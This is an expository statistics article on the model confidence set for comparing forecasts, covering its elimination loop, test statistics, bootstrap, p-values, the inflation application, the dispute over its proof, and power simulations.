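A firm might still be good at forecasting one variable. Qu and colleagues tested each of the 14 variables separately. For two of them, they found a firm that beat the survey average, but tests at the 10% level would produce an average of 1.4 such results by chance. A single test of all 1,001 combinations of firm and variable found one success, the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board's payroll forecasts, with a p-value of 0.03. That result disappeared when the test included only firms that had made at least 25 forecasts.

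This study also provides evidence on Hansen's two changes. Without studentising, the overall tests rejected nothing, not even against the simple regression, and the p-values ran from 0.19 to 0.99. This happened because forecast errors differ greatly in size across variables, and the noisiest variables dominated the maximum. A method of setting aside clearly poor comparisons, similar in spirit to Hansen's threshold, produced no further rejections.

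The failure to find economists who beat the survey average is weak evidence that none exist, since many firms had short records. The average is also hard to beat, because independent errors partly cancel when forecasts are averaged. But the data were enough to show that 36 firms were worse than the average, so a much better firm would probably have shown up too. Qu and colleagues advise using the group average instead of relying on a forecaster with a good record, which seems sound on this evidence.

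### What depends on the benchmark

Whether economists appear skilled depends on whether they face the regression or the average. The benchmark also has the usual advantage of a null hypothesis. In the running example, each model could be the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Largest statistic of any rival | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.25 (B) | 1 |
| B | 1.25 (A) | 0.27 |
| C | 2.00 (A) | 0.072 |
| D | 3.00 (A) | 0.005 |
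| E | 5.00 (A) | <0.001 |

The p-values account for four rivals, with their loss differentials centred at zero. With either B or C as the benchmark, an evaluator would find no significantly better rival but could not conclude that the benchmark is the best. With E as the benchmark, the test rejects the null and all four rivals beat E, but this does not show how the rivals compare with one another.

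Qu and colleagues still prefer a benchmark to a model confidence set for their purpose, because a set of the best forecasters in a poor field may contain only those who are "less bad", while a benchmark provides an outside standard. This is a good reason when the evaluator wants to know whether forecasters have skill worth paying for. It doesn't help when the candidates are the only forecasts available and nobody has a reason to choose one of them as the benchmark.

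### Making each model the benchmark in turn

The evaluator can avoid choosing a benchmark by testing each of the five models against the other four and keeping those that are not rejected. At the 5% level these are A, B and C. Some newer procedures use the same idea but split the sample to make each test simpler.

This set has pointwise coverage because no rival is better than a model in the best set, so a test with that model as the benchmark wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time. If only one model is best, pointwise coverage is enough without a correction for running five tests, because the other four tests concern models that should be excluded.

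When several models tie for best, each has a 5% chance of being dropped. If all five are equally good, some pair differs by more than 2.16 standard errors in about 20% of samples, so the set contains all five only about 80% of the time. Hansen and colleagues require a model confidence set to have uniform coverage, which at the 95% level means that it contains all the best models together at least 95% of the time. The evaluator can guarantee this with a Bonferroni correction, running each of the five benchmark tests at the 1% level, which raises the critical value from 2.16 to 2.77.

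In the example the stricter tests also keep A, B and C, but they have less power. If the gaps in the table were the true ones, the comparison with A alone would eliminate D in 80% of new samples at the 5% level and in 59% at the 1% level. With 100 candidates each test would have to use a level of 0.05%, and the set would retain many models that a more efficient procedure could remove. Hansen and colleagues avoid dividing the level by the number of candidates. They test whether all the models in a group are equally good, remove one model after each rejection, and use the same significance level at every step.

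## How the model confidence set is built

The model confidence set consists of the models that survive successive tests of equal accuracy. Hansen and colleagues compare it to a confidence interval, which is wide when the data contain little information about the unknown number. The set likewise contains many models, possibly all of them, when the data cannot separate good forecasts from bad ones, and it shrinks towards the set of best models as the data become more informative.

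### The loop

Let $\mathcal M^0$ be the candidate set and $\mathcal M^*$ the best set. The evaluator does not know $\mathcal M^*$ and tries to reach it by removing inferior models from $\mathcal M^0$. This takes two tools. One is an equivalence test, which tests whether all the models in a group $\mathcal M$ have the same expected loss:

$$H_{0,\mathcal M}:\ \mu_{ij}=0\quad\text{for all } i,j\in\mathcal M.$$

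The other is an elimination rule, which picks the model to remove when the test rejects. The procedure is then a short loop:

1. Start with $\mathcal M=\mathcal M^0$.
2. Test $H_{0,\mathcal M}$ at the level $\alpha$, for example 5%.
3. If the test does not reject, stop. The models in $\mathcal M$ are the model confidence set at the level $1-\alpha$.
4. If the test rejects, remove the model that the elimination rule picks and go back to step 2.

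The loop always leaves at least one model, because a single model has no rival to differ from.

An evaluator who already has a table of DM statistics can use the range statistic, which is the largest of them in absolute value:

$$T_R=\max_{i,j\in\mathcal M}|t_{ij}|,\qquad t_{ij}=\frac{\bar d_{ij}}{\sqrt{\widehat{\text{var}}(\bar d_{ij})}}.$$

Its elimination rule is

$$e_R=\arg\max_{i\in\mathcal M}\ \max_{j\in\mathcal M}\, t_{ij},$$

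which removes the model that trails some rival by the largest number of standard errors. In the running example, the range formula supplies the critical values, and the loop takes three steps:

| Models remaining | Largest DM statistic | 5% critical value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 5.00 (E against A) | 2.73 | remove E |
| A, B, C, D | 3.00 (D against A) | 2.57 | remove D |
| A, B, C | 2.00 (C against A) | 2.34 | stop |

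The 95% model confidence set contains A, B and C. The critical value falls at each step because a smaller group has fewer pairs that could differ by chance.

An ordinary test of each model against A, the model with the lowest average loss, rejects equally good models too often because A was chosen using the same data. Here it would keep only A and B, since C trails A by 2.00 standard errors and the cutoff is 1.96. If A, B and C were equally good, this method would drop at least one of them in 12% of samples, while the loop, at its last step, would do so in 5%.

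Bonferroni's correction of the pairwise table also kept A, B and C, but adding 95 very poor forecasts would raise its threshold enough to keep D as well. The model confidence set procedure would remove the poor forecasts first, then compare the original five using the same critical values as before, and again keep only A, B and C.

### Why the errors do not add up

The loop can run dozens of tests at the 5% level without correcting for their number. Suppose that A and B tie for best among five models. The groups of five, four and three models each contain an inferior model, so rejecting equality is correct for all of them. The only true hypothesis in the sequence is that A and B are equally good, and the test wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time. The loop stops at the first test that does not reject, so no later test can produce an error.

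The general argument makes three assumptions about what happens as the sample grows:

- The test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$.
- The test rejects a false one with probability approaching 1.
- While inferior models remain, the probability that the elimination rule picks a member of the best set approaches zero.

Under these assumptions the loop removes all the inferior models before it questions a best one. It reaches the group $\mathcal M^*$ intact, and the test of that group is the first that can remove a best model. Further best models may go after that, but only in samples where the loop has already made an error, so they do not raise the probability of at least one. In the limit, therefore,

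$$P(\mathcal M^*\subseteq\widehat{\mathcal M}_{1-\alpha})\ \ge\ 1-\alpha,$$

where $\widehat{\mathcal M}_{1-\alpha}$ is the model confidence set. This is uniform coverage, and the reasoning resembles that for Holm's method, where only the first false rejection matters.

If only one model is best, the probability that the confidence set contains exactly that model approaches 1 as the sample grows, because the loop never removes the last remaining model. If several models tie for best, the loop can still remove one of them in up to 5% of samples, however much data there is.

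In short samples, the test often lacks the power to reject a false hypothesis, so the loop stops early and leaves inferior models in the set. Hansen and colleagues consider this a strength because the set should be large when the data are uninformative. Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, dispute the proof, objecting that it applies assumptions about groups fixed in advance to groups selected using the data.

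### Comparing each model with the average

The range statistic requires every pairwise comparison. The max statistic instead compares each model with the average of all the models still in the group. Let $\bar L_i$ be the average loss of model $i$ and $\bar L_\cdot$ the mean of these averages over the group. Then

$$t_{i\cdot}=\frac{\bar L_i-\bar L_\cdot}{\sqrt{\widehat{\text{var}}(\bar L_i-\bar L_\cdot)}},\qquad T_{\max}=\max_{i\in\mathcal M}t_{i\cdot},\qquad e_{\max}=\arg\max_{i\in\mathcal M}t_{i\cdot}.$$

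The test rejects when some model is much worse than the average, and the loop removes that model. The average can include the model itself, because every model's expected loss equals the average exactly when all the expected losses are equal.

In the running example, E is 0.22 above the average of the five, which is 4.35 standard errors against a critical value of 2.33. D is then 2.35 standard errors above the average of the remaining four, just over the critical value of 2.24. C is 1.59 standard errors above the average of the last three, below the critical value of 2.13. The max statistic therefore gives the same set as the range statistic, though D was much closer to being kept than under the range statistic.

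The two statistics can also disagree sharply. Suppose that nine of ten forecasts have the same average loss, the tenth has a loss lower by 0.32, and each pairwise gap again has a standard error of 0.08. The best forecast leads every rival by 4.0 standard errors, against a critical value of 3.16 for ten models, so the loop with the range statistic removes all nine rivals. The max statistic keeps all ten, because the average over all the forecasts is close to the loss of the nine poor ones. Each of them is only 0.6 standard errors above it, against a critical value of 2.58. The max statistic works best in the opposite case, where one forecast is worse than the other nine by the same 0.32 and is therefore 5.4 standard errors above the average.

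The range and max statistics can also disagree with only three models. The earlier forecasts P, Q and R have average losses of 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10. Q is a minor variant of P, and the gap between them has a standard error of only 0.02. If the gaps from R to each of the others have standard errors of 0.08, the range statistic is 2.5, above the critical value of about 2.3. The loop removes Q and then keeps P and R, although R has the highest average loss. The max statistic keeps all three models, because Q's loss equals the average across the three and R's is less than one standard error above it.

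Both statistics are in current use. *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models* (2026) uses the range statistic to compare forecasts of large financial losses, and *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) uses the max statistic for the same kind of problem. The choice can change the set, so a published set is hard to interpret unless its authors name the statistic. The range statistic seems the better choice when a long list contains many mediocre models and perhaps one good one.

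### Finding out which model to remove

Statisticians have a more traditional way to test whether several means are equal, which is to combine all the differences into one quadratic form. For $m$ models, the evaluator forms a vector $\bar X$ of $m-1$ independent contrasts between the average losses, such as each model's loss minus the last model's, and computes

$$T_Q=n\,\bar X'\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\bar X,$$

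where $\hat\Sigma$ estimates the long-run covariance matrix of the contrasts. If all the models are equally good, $T_Q$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom in large samples.

The $T_Q$ test can be more powerful than the range and max statistics, but it may reject without identifying an inferior model. For example, four forecasts might have the running example's standard errors, with an average loss of 1.00 for two of them and 1.20 for the other two. The largest DM statistic is 2.5, below the critical value of 2.57 for four models, and the max statistic is 2.04, below its critical value of 2.24. $T_Q$ is 12.5, above its critical value of 7.81, because it adds up several moderate differences. The evaluator can be confident that the four forecasts are not equally good, but no single comparison is strong enough to justify removing a particular one.

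An evaluator can still use the quadratic test by applying it to the smaller groups within any group it rejects, a method called closed testing. But five models contain 26 groups of two or more, and twenty models contain over a million. The test also requires an estimate of the whole covariance matrix, which has 4,950 distinct entries for 100 models, too many to estimate reliably from most evaluation samples.

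Removing the wrong model can break the guarantee even when the test is sound. Suppose two models tie for best, one with steady losses and the other with erratic losses. A third model is a close variant of the steady one, with an expected loss 0.10 higher. The standard error of the loss gap is 0.02 between the steady model and its variant, and 0.20 between the erratic model and either of the others. The range test almost always rejects, because the steady model and its variant are five standard errors apart. If the evaluator then removes the model with the highest average loss, that will be the erratic model in about 31% of samples, although it is one of the best. The range statistic's own rule would almost always remove the variant.

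Hansen and colleagues therefore require the test and the elimination rule to be coherent. Let $P_0$ be the probability distribution that the data would have if the evaluator shifted every model's losses so that all expected losses were equal. Coherence means that

$$P(\text{the test rejects and the rule picks a best model})\ \le\ P_0(\text{the test rejects}).$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary false rejection rate, which the test keeps at $\alpha$. A rejection is therefore evidence against the model that the rule picks.

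The range and max statistics, each with its own rule, both satisfy this condition. Write $T_i$ for model $i$'s own statistic, either $t_{i\cdot}$ or its largest $t_{ij}$ against any rival. The test statistic is the largest $T_i$, and the rule removes the model that produced it. If that model belongs to the best set, some best model must have a $T_i$ above the critical value $c$. A best model's expected loss is no higher than anyone else's, so shifting all the expected losses to equality can only make a large $T_i$ more likely. And the largest $T_i$ among all the models is at least as large as the largest among the best ones. Together,

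$$P(T>c,\ e\in\mathcal M^*)\le P\Big(\max_{i\in\mathcal M^*}T_i>c\Big)\le P_0\Big(\max_{i\in\mathcal M^*}T_i>c\Big)\le P_0(T>c).$$

An early version of the procedure, in *Choosing the Best Volatility Models* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2003), paired the test and the elimination rule differently. It tested with the range statistic or the sum of all the squared DM statistics, then removed the model that was worst relative to the average.

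### The bootstrap, step by step

With real losses, unlike those of the running example, the distribution of the largest statistic depends on all the correlations between the models, and the evaluator estimates it with a block bootstrap. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2010), in their *Appendix* to the article, give the recipe for the max statistic:

1. Choose a block length $l$ and create $B$ block bootstrap samples of $n$ periods, returning to the beginning of the data if a block runs past the end. Save the list of periods in each sample.
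2. Compute each model's average loss $\bar L_i$ and its average loss $\bar L^*_{b,i}$ in every artificial sample $b$. Store the difference, $\zeta^*_{b,i}=\bar L^*_{b,i}-\bar L_i$.
3. For the models still in the group, compute the mean $\zeta^*_{b,\cdot}$ within each artificial sample and estimate the variance of each model's distance from the average as
$$\widehat{\text{var}}(\bar L_i-\bar L_\cdot)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\zeta^*_{b,i}-\zeta^*_{b,\cdot}\big)^2.$$
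4. Compute $T_{\max}$ from the real data, and from each artificial sample compute
$$T^*_{b,\max}=\max_{i\in\mathcal M}\frac{\zeta^*_{b,i}-\zeta^*_{b,\cdot}}{\sqrt{\widehat{\text{var}}(\bar L_i-\bar L_\cdot)}}.$$
5. The p-value is the share of artificial samples in which $T^*_{b,\max}$ is at least as large as $T_{\max}$. If it is below $\alpha$, remove the model with the largest $t_{i\cdot}$ and return to step 3.

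The inequality in the *Appendix*'s formula for the p-value is reversed. This must be a misprint, because the formula as printed would make the loop keep clearly unequal models together and break up equal ones. The article has the correct inequality in its version for regression models.

Subtracting $\bar L_i$ in step 2 makes the artificial data satisfy the hypothesis of equal expected loss, as in White's Reality Check. Every round of the loop reuses the saved samples, so a model is not eliminated merely because one round used different random draws. With 100 models and 5,000 artificial samples, the computer stores only about half a million numbers and never estimates a covariance matrix. The range statistic uses the difference $\zeta^*_{b,i}-\zeta^*_{b,j}$ for each pair instead of the distance from the average, and this takes much longer to compute when there are many models.

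Hansen and colleagues suggest trying several block lengths and checking that the result does not change. In their comparison of monthly inflation forecasts, they used blocks of 12 months and checked 6 and 9. Most p-values hardly moved, but a few borderline ones did. In one comparison for 1970–1983, the p-value of a no-change forecast was 0.077 with blocks of 6, 0.174 with blocks of 9 and 0.109 with blocks of 12, so it fell outside the 90% set only with the shortest blocks. A model that close to the 0.10 cutoff is best treated as undecided.

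Many researchers use ready-made software, such as the R package described in *The Model Confidence Set package for R* (Bernardi and Catania, 2015). *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models* uses this package with 5,000 artificial samples and an automatically chosen block length of at least three days.

### A p-value for each model

An evaluator who reports only the 95% set leaves readers unable to see which models would be in the 90% set. Hansen and colleagues therefore attach a p-value to every model. To compute them, the evaluator continues the loop until one model is left, whether or not the tests reject, and notes the p-value of each test. A model's MCS p-value is the largest p-value among the test that led to its removal and all the tests before it. The last model gets a p-value of 1 by convention. Their illustration shows how the two columns differ:

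| Order of removal | p-value of the test | MCS p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| … | … | … |
| last | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model that leaves third shows why the running maximum is necessary. Its own test has a p-value of 0.02, but at the 3% level the loop would have stopped one step earlier, when the test gave 0.04, and the model would have stayed in the set. With the running maximum, a model belongs to the $1-\alpha$ set exactly when its MCS p-value is at least $\alpha$. In the table, the 95% set leaves out the first four models and the 90% set the first six.

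In the running example, the MCS p-values from the range statistic are below 0.001 for E, 0.014 for D, 0.11 for C, 0.21 for B and 1 for A. The 99% set therefore contains A, B, C and D, the 90% and 95% sets contain A, B and C, and the 75% set contains only A. A lower confidence level gives a smaller set, which can look more precise, but it also raises the chance of dropping a best model.

The MCS p-value is not the probability that a model is the best. The five values in the example add up to more than 1.3, and A's value of 1 does not mean that A is certainly the best, since every MCS comparison gives some model that value. The p-value also does not compare a model with the leader. C's p-value is 0.11, while the ordinary DM test of C against A gives 0.046.

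The set of best models is a fixed feature of the population. The confidence set changes from sample to sample, and the 95% refers to how often it covers the whole set of best models. Even researchers who use the procedure sometimes describe it loosely. Samuels and Sekkel (2013), in *Forecasting with Many Models*, write that it can show how often, over many repeated samples, a particular model would belong to the set of best models, as if that set varied. *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models* describes the confidence set as the models that cannot be statistically distinguished from the best one, which fits the shortcut that kept only A and B better than it fits the loop.

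### Forecasts of US inflation

The size of the set depended on the data in the article's main application, which addressed the disputed question of whether Phillips curve models can beat a no-change forecast. Hansen and colleagues compared 19 forecasts of US inflation. One used the unemployment rate, as in the conventional Phillips curve, and 15 replaced it with another measure of economic activity or a transformed version of one. The others were an autoregression and two no-change forecasts, one based on last month's inflation and the other on the past year's. They estimated the models on rolling windows of fixed length, so that the loss differentials could be stationary, and evaluated the forecasts for 1970–1983 and 1984–1996 separately. The table gives the root mean squared error of five of the forecasts, with the MCS p-value in brackets, for inflation measured by the consumer price index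 (CPI) and by the price index for personal consumption expenditure (PCE).

| | CPI, 1970–83 | CPI, 1984–96 | PCE, 1970–83 | PCE, 1984–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change from last month | 3.29 (0.001) | 2.14 (0.122) | 2.21 (0.042) | 1.75 (0.113) |
| No change from past year | 2.80 (0.006) | 1.21 (1.00) | 2.10 (0.109) | 0.89 (1.00) |
| Autoregression | 2.80 (0.004) | 1.33 (0.736) | 2.03 (0.145) | 1.07 (0.411) |
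| Unemployment rate | 2.64 (0.034) | 1.39 (0.736) | 2.08 (0.098) | 1.16 (0.325) |
| Building permits | 2.11 (1.00) | 1.58 (0.579) | 1.97 (0.364) | 1.03 (0.411) |
| Size of the 90% set (of 19) | 9 | 19 | 13 | 19 |
| Size of the 75% set (of 19) | 7 | 18 | 9 | 18 |

In the volatile years to 1983, the procedure removed about half the CPI forecasts. Inflation hardly moved in the years that followed, and the 90% set kept every forecast, including one whose root mean squared error was 77% higher than the leader's. The forecast from last month's inflation never enters the 75% set, but the 90% set includes it in the later period, when its p-values are 0.122 and 0.113. The article's introduction omits this exception and states that the forecast never enters the set.

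Stock and Watson's case for Phillips curve models fits the early period, when neither no-change forecast is in the 75% set. Atkeson and Ohanian's reply fits the later period, when the past year's inflation rate ranked first among the forecasts. But 17 other forecasts are also in the 75% set, so the later years are weak evidence against Phillips curve models. Even the early period does not clearly support the conventional Phillips curve, because the forecast from the level of unemployment is outside the 90% set for both measures of inflation, while one that uses the change in unemployment is inside the 75% set.

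A second comparison shows how much a model's p-value depends on its rivals. Hansen and colleagues replaced most of the list with 20 forecasts that pool information from a large set of economic indicators, some by averaging many forecasts and others by extracting a few common factors. The forecast from the unemployment rate stayed on the list with the same errors, but its p-value for the CPI in 1984–1996 fell from 0.736 to 0.022. The p-value of the forecast from last month's inflation fell from 0.122 to below 0.001. One likely reason is that the procedure in the supplement uses the max statistic, which compares every model with the average of the list, so a new list changes both the average and the noise in it. A model outside the set is therefore inferior to something on that particular list, and being in the set doesn't show that a model is good in general.

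The loop also works with scores that use the whole sample, which Diebold prefers for comparing models. Hansen and colleagues compared 25 regressions that explain the interest rate set by the US Federal Reserve, using likelihood-based criteria such as the Akaike criterion. The procedure could not distinguish most of them with data from 1979 to 2006. The surviving regressions all included the previous quarter's interest rate, but they used different measures of economic activity.

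### Using the models in the set

A set with several members does not identify a single model to use. A forecaster who needs one forecast can still reasonably choose the model with the lowest average loss, and can use cost or simplicity to choose between members with similar losses. An evaluator with a benchmark can also check whether it is in the set. In the running example, someone currently using D has good reason to replace it, while someone using C does not yet have strong evidence for a change.

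Hansen and colleagues also suggested, in 2003, averaging the members' forecasts, with equal weights when the set is too large to estimate the correlations between its members. They had compared 55 models of stock market volatility over 802 trading days. The set contained about a third of the models under squared error and only one under absolute error. To check whether the average is superior, they proposed adding it to the candidates and building the set again. If it is superior, the new set should contain nothing else. The check is fair only if the average is tested on new data, because an average of models that did well in one sample will tend to look good in that sample.

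In *Model Confidence Sets and forecast combination*, Samuels and Sekkel (2017) tested whether removing models before averaging makes forecasts of the US economy more accurate. The 2013 version of the study starts from 126 simple models, each of which predicts a variable from its own past and one other economic indicator. Every quarter, the procedure builds a model confidence set from the previous 20 quarters of forecasts, then averages its members' predictions for a period that played no part in the selection.

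For growth in gross domestic product (GDP) one year ahead, the average forecast of all 126 models had a mean squared error of 4.50. Averaging only the 10% of models with the lowest past errors reduced it to 3.80, and averaging only the models in the confidence set reduced it to 3.01. The confidence set also improved on the full average for industrial production, employment, housing starts and inflation. It did better than the 10% rule for GDP and inflation, and slightly worse for the other three.

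Most of the gains came from the turbulent years before 1985, when the GDP error fell from 9.39 to 3.88. From 1985 to mid-2007 it fell only from 2.25 to 1.94. Samuels and Sekkel used the procedure again to compare 12 combination and other forecasts over the full period, and the average of all 126 models stayed in the 90% set for all five variables. The improvement is therefore large in the sample but not firmly established.

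Samuels and Sekkel kept models with an MCS p-value of at least 0.50, an unusually high cut-off, after finding that values between 0.30 and 0.60 worked best. With only 20 quarters of data, a cut-off of 0.05 or 0.10 removes few models, so the forecaster gains little. But a set with a cut-off of 0.50 has a confidence level of only 50%, and it serves here to filter out poor models rather than to identify the best ones. They also chose the cut-off after seeing how each value performed over the same period, which probably overstates the reported gains, although a wide range of cut-offs gave similar results.

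In their simulations, filtering models with the set before averaging left the average's error unchanged when there were 50 unrelated predictors of equal value, but reduced it by 17% when a few predictors carried most of the information and the outcome was fairly predictable. This suggests that a forecaster with a short list of sensible models has less to gain from removing some of them than one whose list comes from a large database.

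Other forecasters use more conventional significance levels. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) applies the procedure at the 10% level to models that estimate Singapore's economic growth before the official figures appear, then combines the models that remain. Testing at that level removes only models with strong evidence against them, so the average may still include several weak ones if the record is too short to identify them.

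## How reliable and how sharp the model confidence set is

The coverage theorem holds as the sample size grows without limit, but forecasters often have only a few hundred periods of data. Simulations can show how often a 90% set computed from so few periods contains all the best models, and how many inferior models it keeps.

### Coverage and size in 250 periods

Hansen and colleagues simulated losses for 10, 40 or 100 models over 250 periods. They ran each setting 2,500 times and built a 90% model confidence set each time. In some settings all the models had the same expected loss. In others the expected losses rose in equal steps, so only one model was best. They also varied the correlation between the models' losses and the amount of volatility clustering, the tendency of turbulent periods to follow one another.

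A tie among all the models is the hardest test of coverage, because the set must then keep every one of them. Without volatility clustering, the set kept them all in 87% to 90% of samples, slightly less often than it should. It did so in 89% to 93% of samples with moderate clustering and 93% to 98% with strong clustering. When a single model was best, the set contained it in about 97% of samples or more.

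The table gives the average number of models in the 90% set with 100 candidates and no volatility clustering. The gap is the difference in expected loss between the best and the worst model, measured in standard deviations of one period's loss.

| Gap from best to worst | Correlation 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all tie) | 97.0 | 96.8 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| 0.32 | 59.9 | 43.9 | 32.5 | 15.0 |
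| 0.63 | 32.3 | 23.0 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 1.26 | 17.0 | 12.4 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| 2.53 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 2.1 |

The set shrinks as the gaps widen and as the losses become more correlated. If each loss has variance 1 and the correlation between losses is $\rho$, a loss differential has variance $2(1-\rho)$. This variance falls from 2 for independent losses to 0.1 when $\rho$ is 0.95, which makes the standard error of the average differential less than a quarter as large. Apart from the smallest sets, the average set in every row of the table except the first contains about as many models as lie within 2.2 standard errors of the best.

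In another experiment with ten models, only neighbours on the list had strongly correlated losses, and raising the correlation reduced power slightly. The benefit of higher correlation seems to depend on whether the inferior models' losses are correlated with those of the best one. In the same experiment, when nine models each trailed the best by 0.2 standard deviations, the procedure needed about 800 periods of data to remove them all.

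If the gaps in the running example were the true ones, then in about 67% of new samples D would trail A by more than 2.57 standard errors, the critical value after E is eliminated. Uncorrected tests would reject equal accuracy of A and D in 85% of samples, and Bonferroni's would in 58%. The set would contain A alone in fewer than a quarter of samples, because even an uncorrected test of A against B seldom rejects equal accuracy.

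*Large-scale model comparison with fast model confidence sets* (Barde, 2025) extended these simulations to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 models, ten of them tied for best, again over 250 periods. The 90% set contained all ten in at least 93.7% of samples in every setting. The share of models it kept hardly changed with the number of models compared. In the setting where it had kept 23 of 100 models, it kept 29% of 500 and 31% of 2,000, or over 600.

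### The dispute about the proof

These results matter more because the proof behind the procedure is disputed. Kim and Ramdas argue that it has a fundamental gap, and credit the observation to the statistician Johanna Ziegel. The theorem's assumptions concern the equivalence test and elimination rule for each fixed group of models, but the procedure tests groups that depend on the data, because the data determine which models have already been eliminated. A test with a 5% error rate on a group chosen in advance may have a different error rate on a group selected using the same data. Kim and Ramdas conclude that the proof needs stronger assumptions.

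For the asymptotic theorem this seems too pessimistic, at least when the candidate set and the distribution of the losses stay fixed. Consider the first time the loop removes a best model. Until then it has removed only inferior ones, so the current group contains the whole best set $\mathcal M^*$. There are only finitely many such groups, and anyone can list them without seeing the data. The test and the elimination rule also have a definite result for each of them in every sample, whether or not the loop gets there. The chance of losing a best model is therefore at most the sum of the chances of an error in each group:

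$$P(\mathcal M^*\not\subseteq\widehat{\mathcal M}_{1-\alpha})\ \le\ P(\text{the test rejects for }\mathcal M^*)\ +\sum_{\mathcal M\supsetneq\mathcal M^*}P(e_{\mathcal M}\in\mathcal M^*).$$

Here $e_{\mathcal M}$ is the model the rule would remove from the group $\mathcal M$. In the limit the first term is at most $\alpha$, because all the models in $\mathcal M^*$ are equally good. Each term in the sum goes to zero, because under the original assumptions, in the limit, the rule does not pick a best model while inferior ones remain. With $k$ inferior models the sum has $2^k-1$ terms, which is seven if A and B tie for best among five models. Since the number of terms is fixed, the whole sum also goes to zero, so the original assumptions are enough for the original limit.

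The same argument does not justify the article's finite-sample theorem. That theorem assumes that, for any group, the chance that the test rejects and a best model is removed is at most $\alpha$. It concludes that the chance that the loop removes a best model is also at most $\alpha$. Suppose that A is the only best model among A, B and C. In 5% of samples, the test of all three removes A. In another 5%, it removes C, and the test of A and B then removes A. In a further 5%, it removes B, and the test of A and C then removes A. Each test removes A in only 5% of samples, as the theorem requires when $\alpha$ is 5%, but the loop removes A in 15%. The example is artificial, because with the range and max statistics the tests of different groups use the same losses, so their errors tend to occur in the same samples. But a valid proof would have to use that fact, and the article's proof does not.

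Near-ties are also a problem for the limit argument. If B's expected loss were only 0.01 higher than A's in the running example, A would have the higher average loss in 45% of samples, and the elimination rule would often pick A for elimination. A longer sample would reduce that figure, but at any length a small enough gap would bring it back to 45%. The theorem therefore gives no sample size at which coverage is close to 95% for every set of gaps.

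Another difficulty arises if the set of candidate models grows with the sample size. Each additional inferior model doubles the number of groups, so the sum over groups may not go to zero even if each term does.

The simulations are reassuring on both points. With 100 models, a correlation of 0.5 and the smallest non-zero gap, neighbouring models were only 0.05 standard errors apart, yet the set contained the best one in 97.6% of samples. Barde's simulations used eight times as many models as periods and found no shortfall in coverage. But they cover only a few well-behaved designs, and Barde relies on the original theorem.

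### Power in long lists

Kim and Ramdas also object that the sets are too large to be useful. They simulated 100 models over 1,000 periods, chose one inferior model and counted how often each of several methods excluded it at the 5% level. They set the standard deviation of each loss to 1 and used three levels of correlation.

In Kim and Ramdas's first design, the best model had an expected loss of 0 and the other 99, including the chosen model, had 0.1. The model confidence set excluded the chosen model in 0.0% to 0.8% of samples. In the next design, the chosen model had an expected loss of 0.2 and its rivals ranged from 0.1 to 1.0, and the model confidence set excluded it in 5% to 14% of samples. The strongest of Kim and Ramdas's tests, which split the sample and compare the chosen model with one promising rival, excluded it in 31% to 99% of samples in the first design and 59% to 99% in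 the next.

Neither statistic would work in the first design. The chosen model is 0.1 worse than the best but only 0.001 worse than the average of the group, so the max statistic has almost nothing to detect. The range statistic would require a lead of about 4.3 standard errors with 100 models, but the true lead is 2.2 standard errors when the losses are independent.

In the remaining design, three models had an expected loss of 0, the chosen model 0.05, and the other 96 a loss of 10. This favours the loop, which removes the 96 bad models first and then compares only four. It excluded the chosen model in 35% to 65% of samples, compared with 30% to 70% for the strongest of Kim and Ramdas's own tests. A long list of models reduces power only slightly when most of them are clearly bad, but greatly when most are mediocre.

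The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model confidence set. Kim and Ramdas's main tests offer only pointwise coverage, while the model confidence set aims for uniform coverage. When 20 models tied for best, one of their pointwise sets contained all 20 in only about 60% of samples. To save time, they also ran the model confidence set with 100 bootstrap samples instead of the software's default of 5,000. A p-value of 0.05 then has a standard error of about 0.02, which is enough to change many decisions. But neither point explains why, in the first two designs, the procedure removed the chosen model in 0.0% of samples when that model was one of the best, far below the 5% error rate allowed.

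The result was similar on real data. In one student competition, 44 classification models predicted labels for 183 test cases, and the 95% model confidence set kept 43 of them. In another, with 39 models and 1,236 test cases, it kept 37. Kim and Ramdas's pointwise sets kept about 17 and 20 models, respectively.

The procedure has more difficulty with trading strategies, because the differences between them are small compared with the noise in their returns. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* describes a 2018 study in which Diego Aparicio and Marcos López de Prado found that the procedure could identify the best strategy within a year of trading only if that strategy had an unrealistically high ratio of return to risk. Their simulated strategies were independent, which makes the task harder than it would be with the correlated strategies that occur in practice.

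### Forecasts of rare losses

The simulations so far used losses with fairly regular distributions. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* studies a case where the losses are anything but regular. A bank's value-at-risk at the 1% level is the threshold that its daily return should fall below on only 1% of days. Evaluators score a forecast $x$ against the return $y$ with the tick loss,

$$L(x,y)=(\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}-p)(x-y),$$

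where $p$ is 0.01 and $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose returns have fat tails and a rival model wrongly assumes a normal distribution. In the study's example, the correct model puts the threshold for a million-dollar portfolio at a loss of $26,147, and the normal model puts it at $22,995. On a day when the return stays above both thresholds, the normal model's tick loss is smaller by 1% of the distance between them. When the return falls below both, its tick loss is larger by 99% of that distance. One very bad day therefore offsets 99 ordinary ones, but a year of 251 trading days should contain only two or three very bad days and has an 8% chance of containing none. Years with too few bad days make the wrong model look better. They also make the loss differential look less variable than it is, so the standard error is too small.

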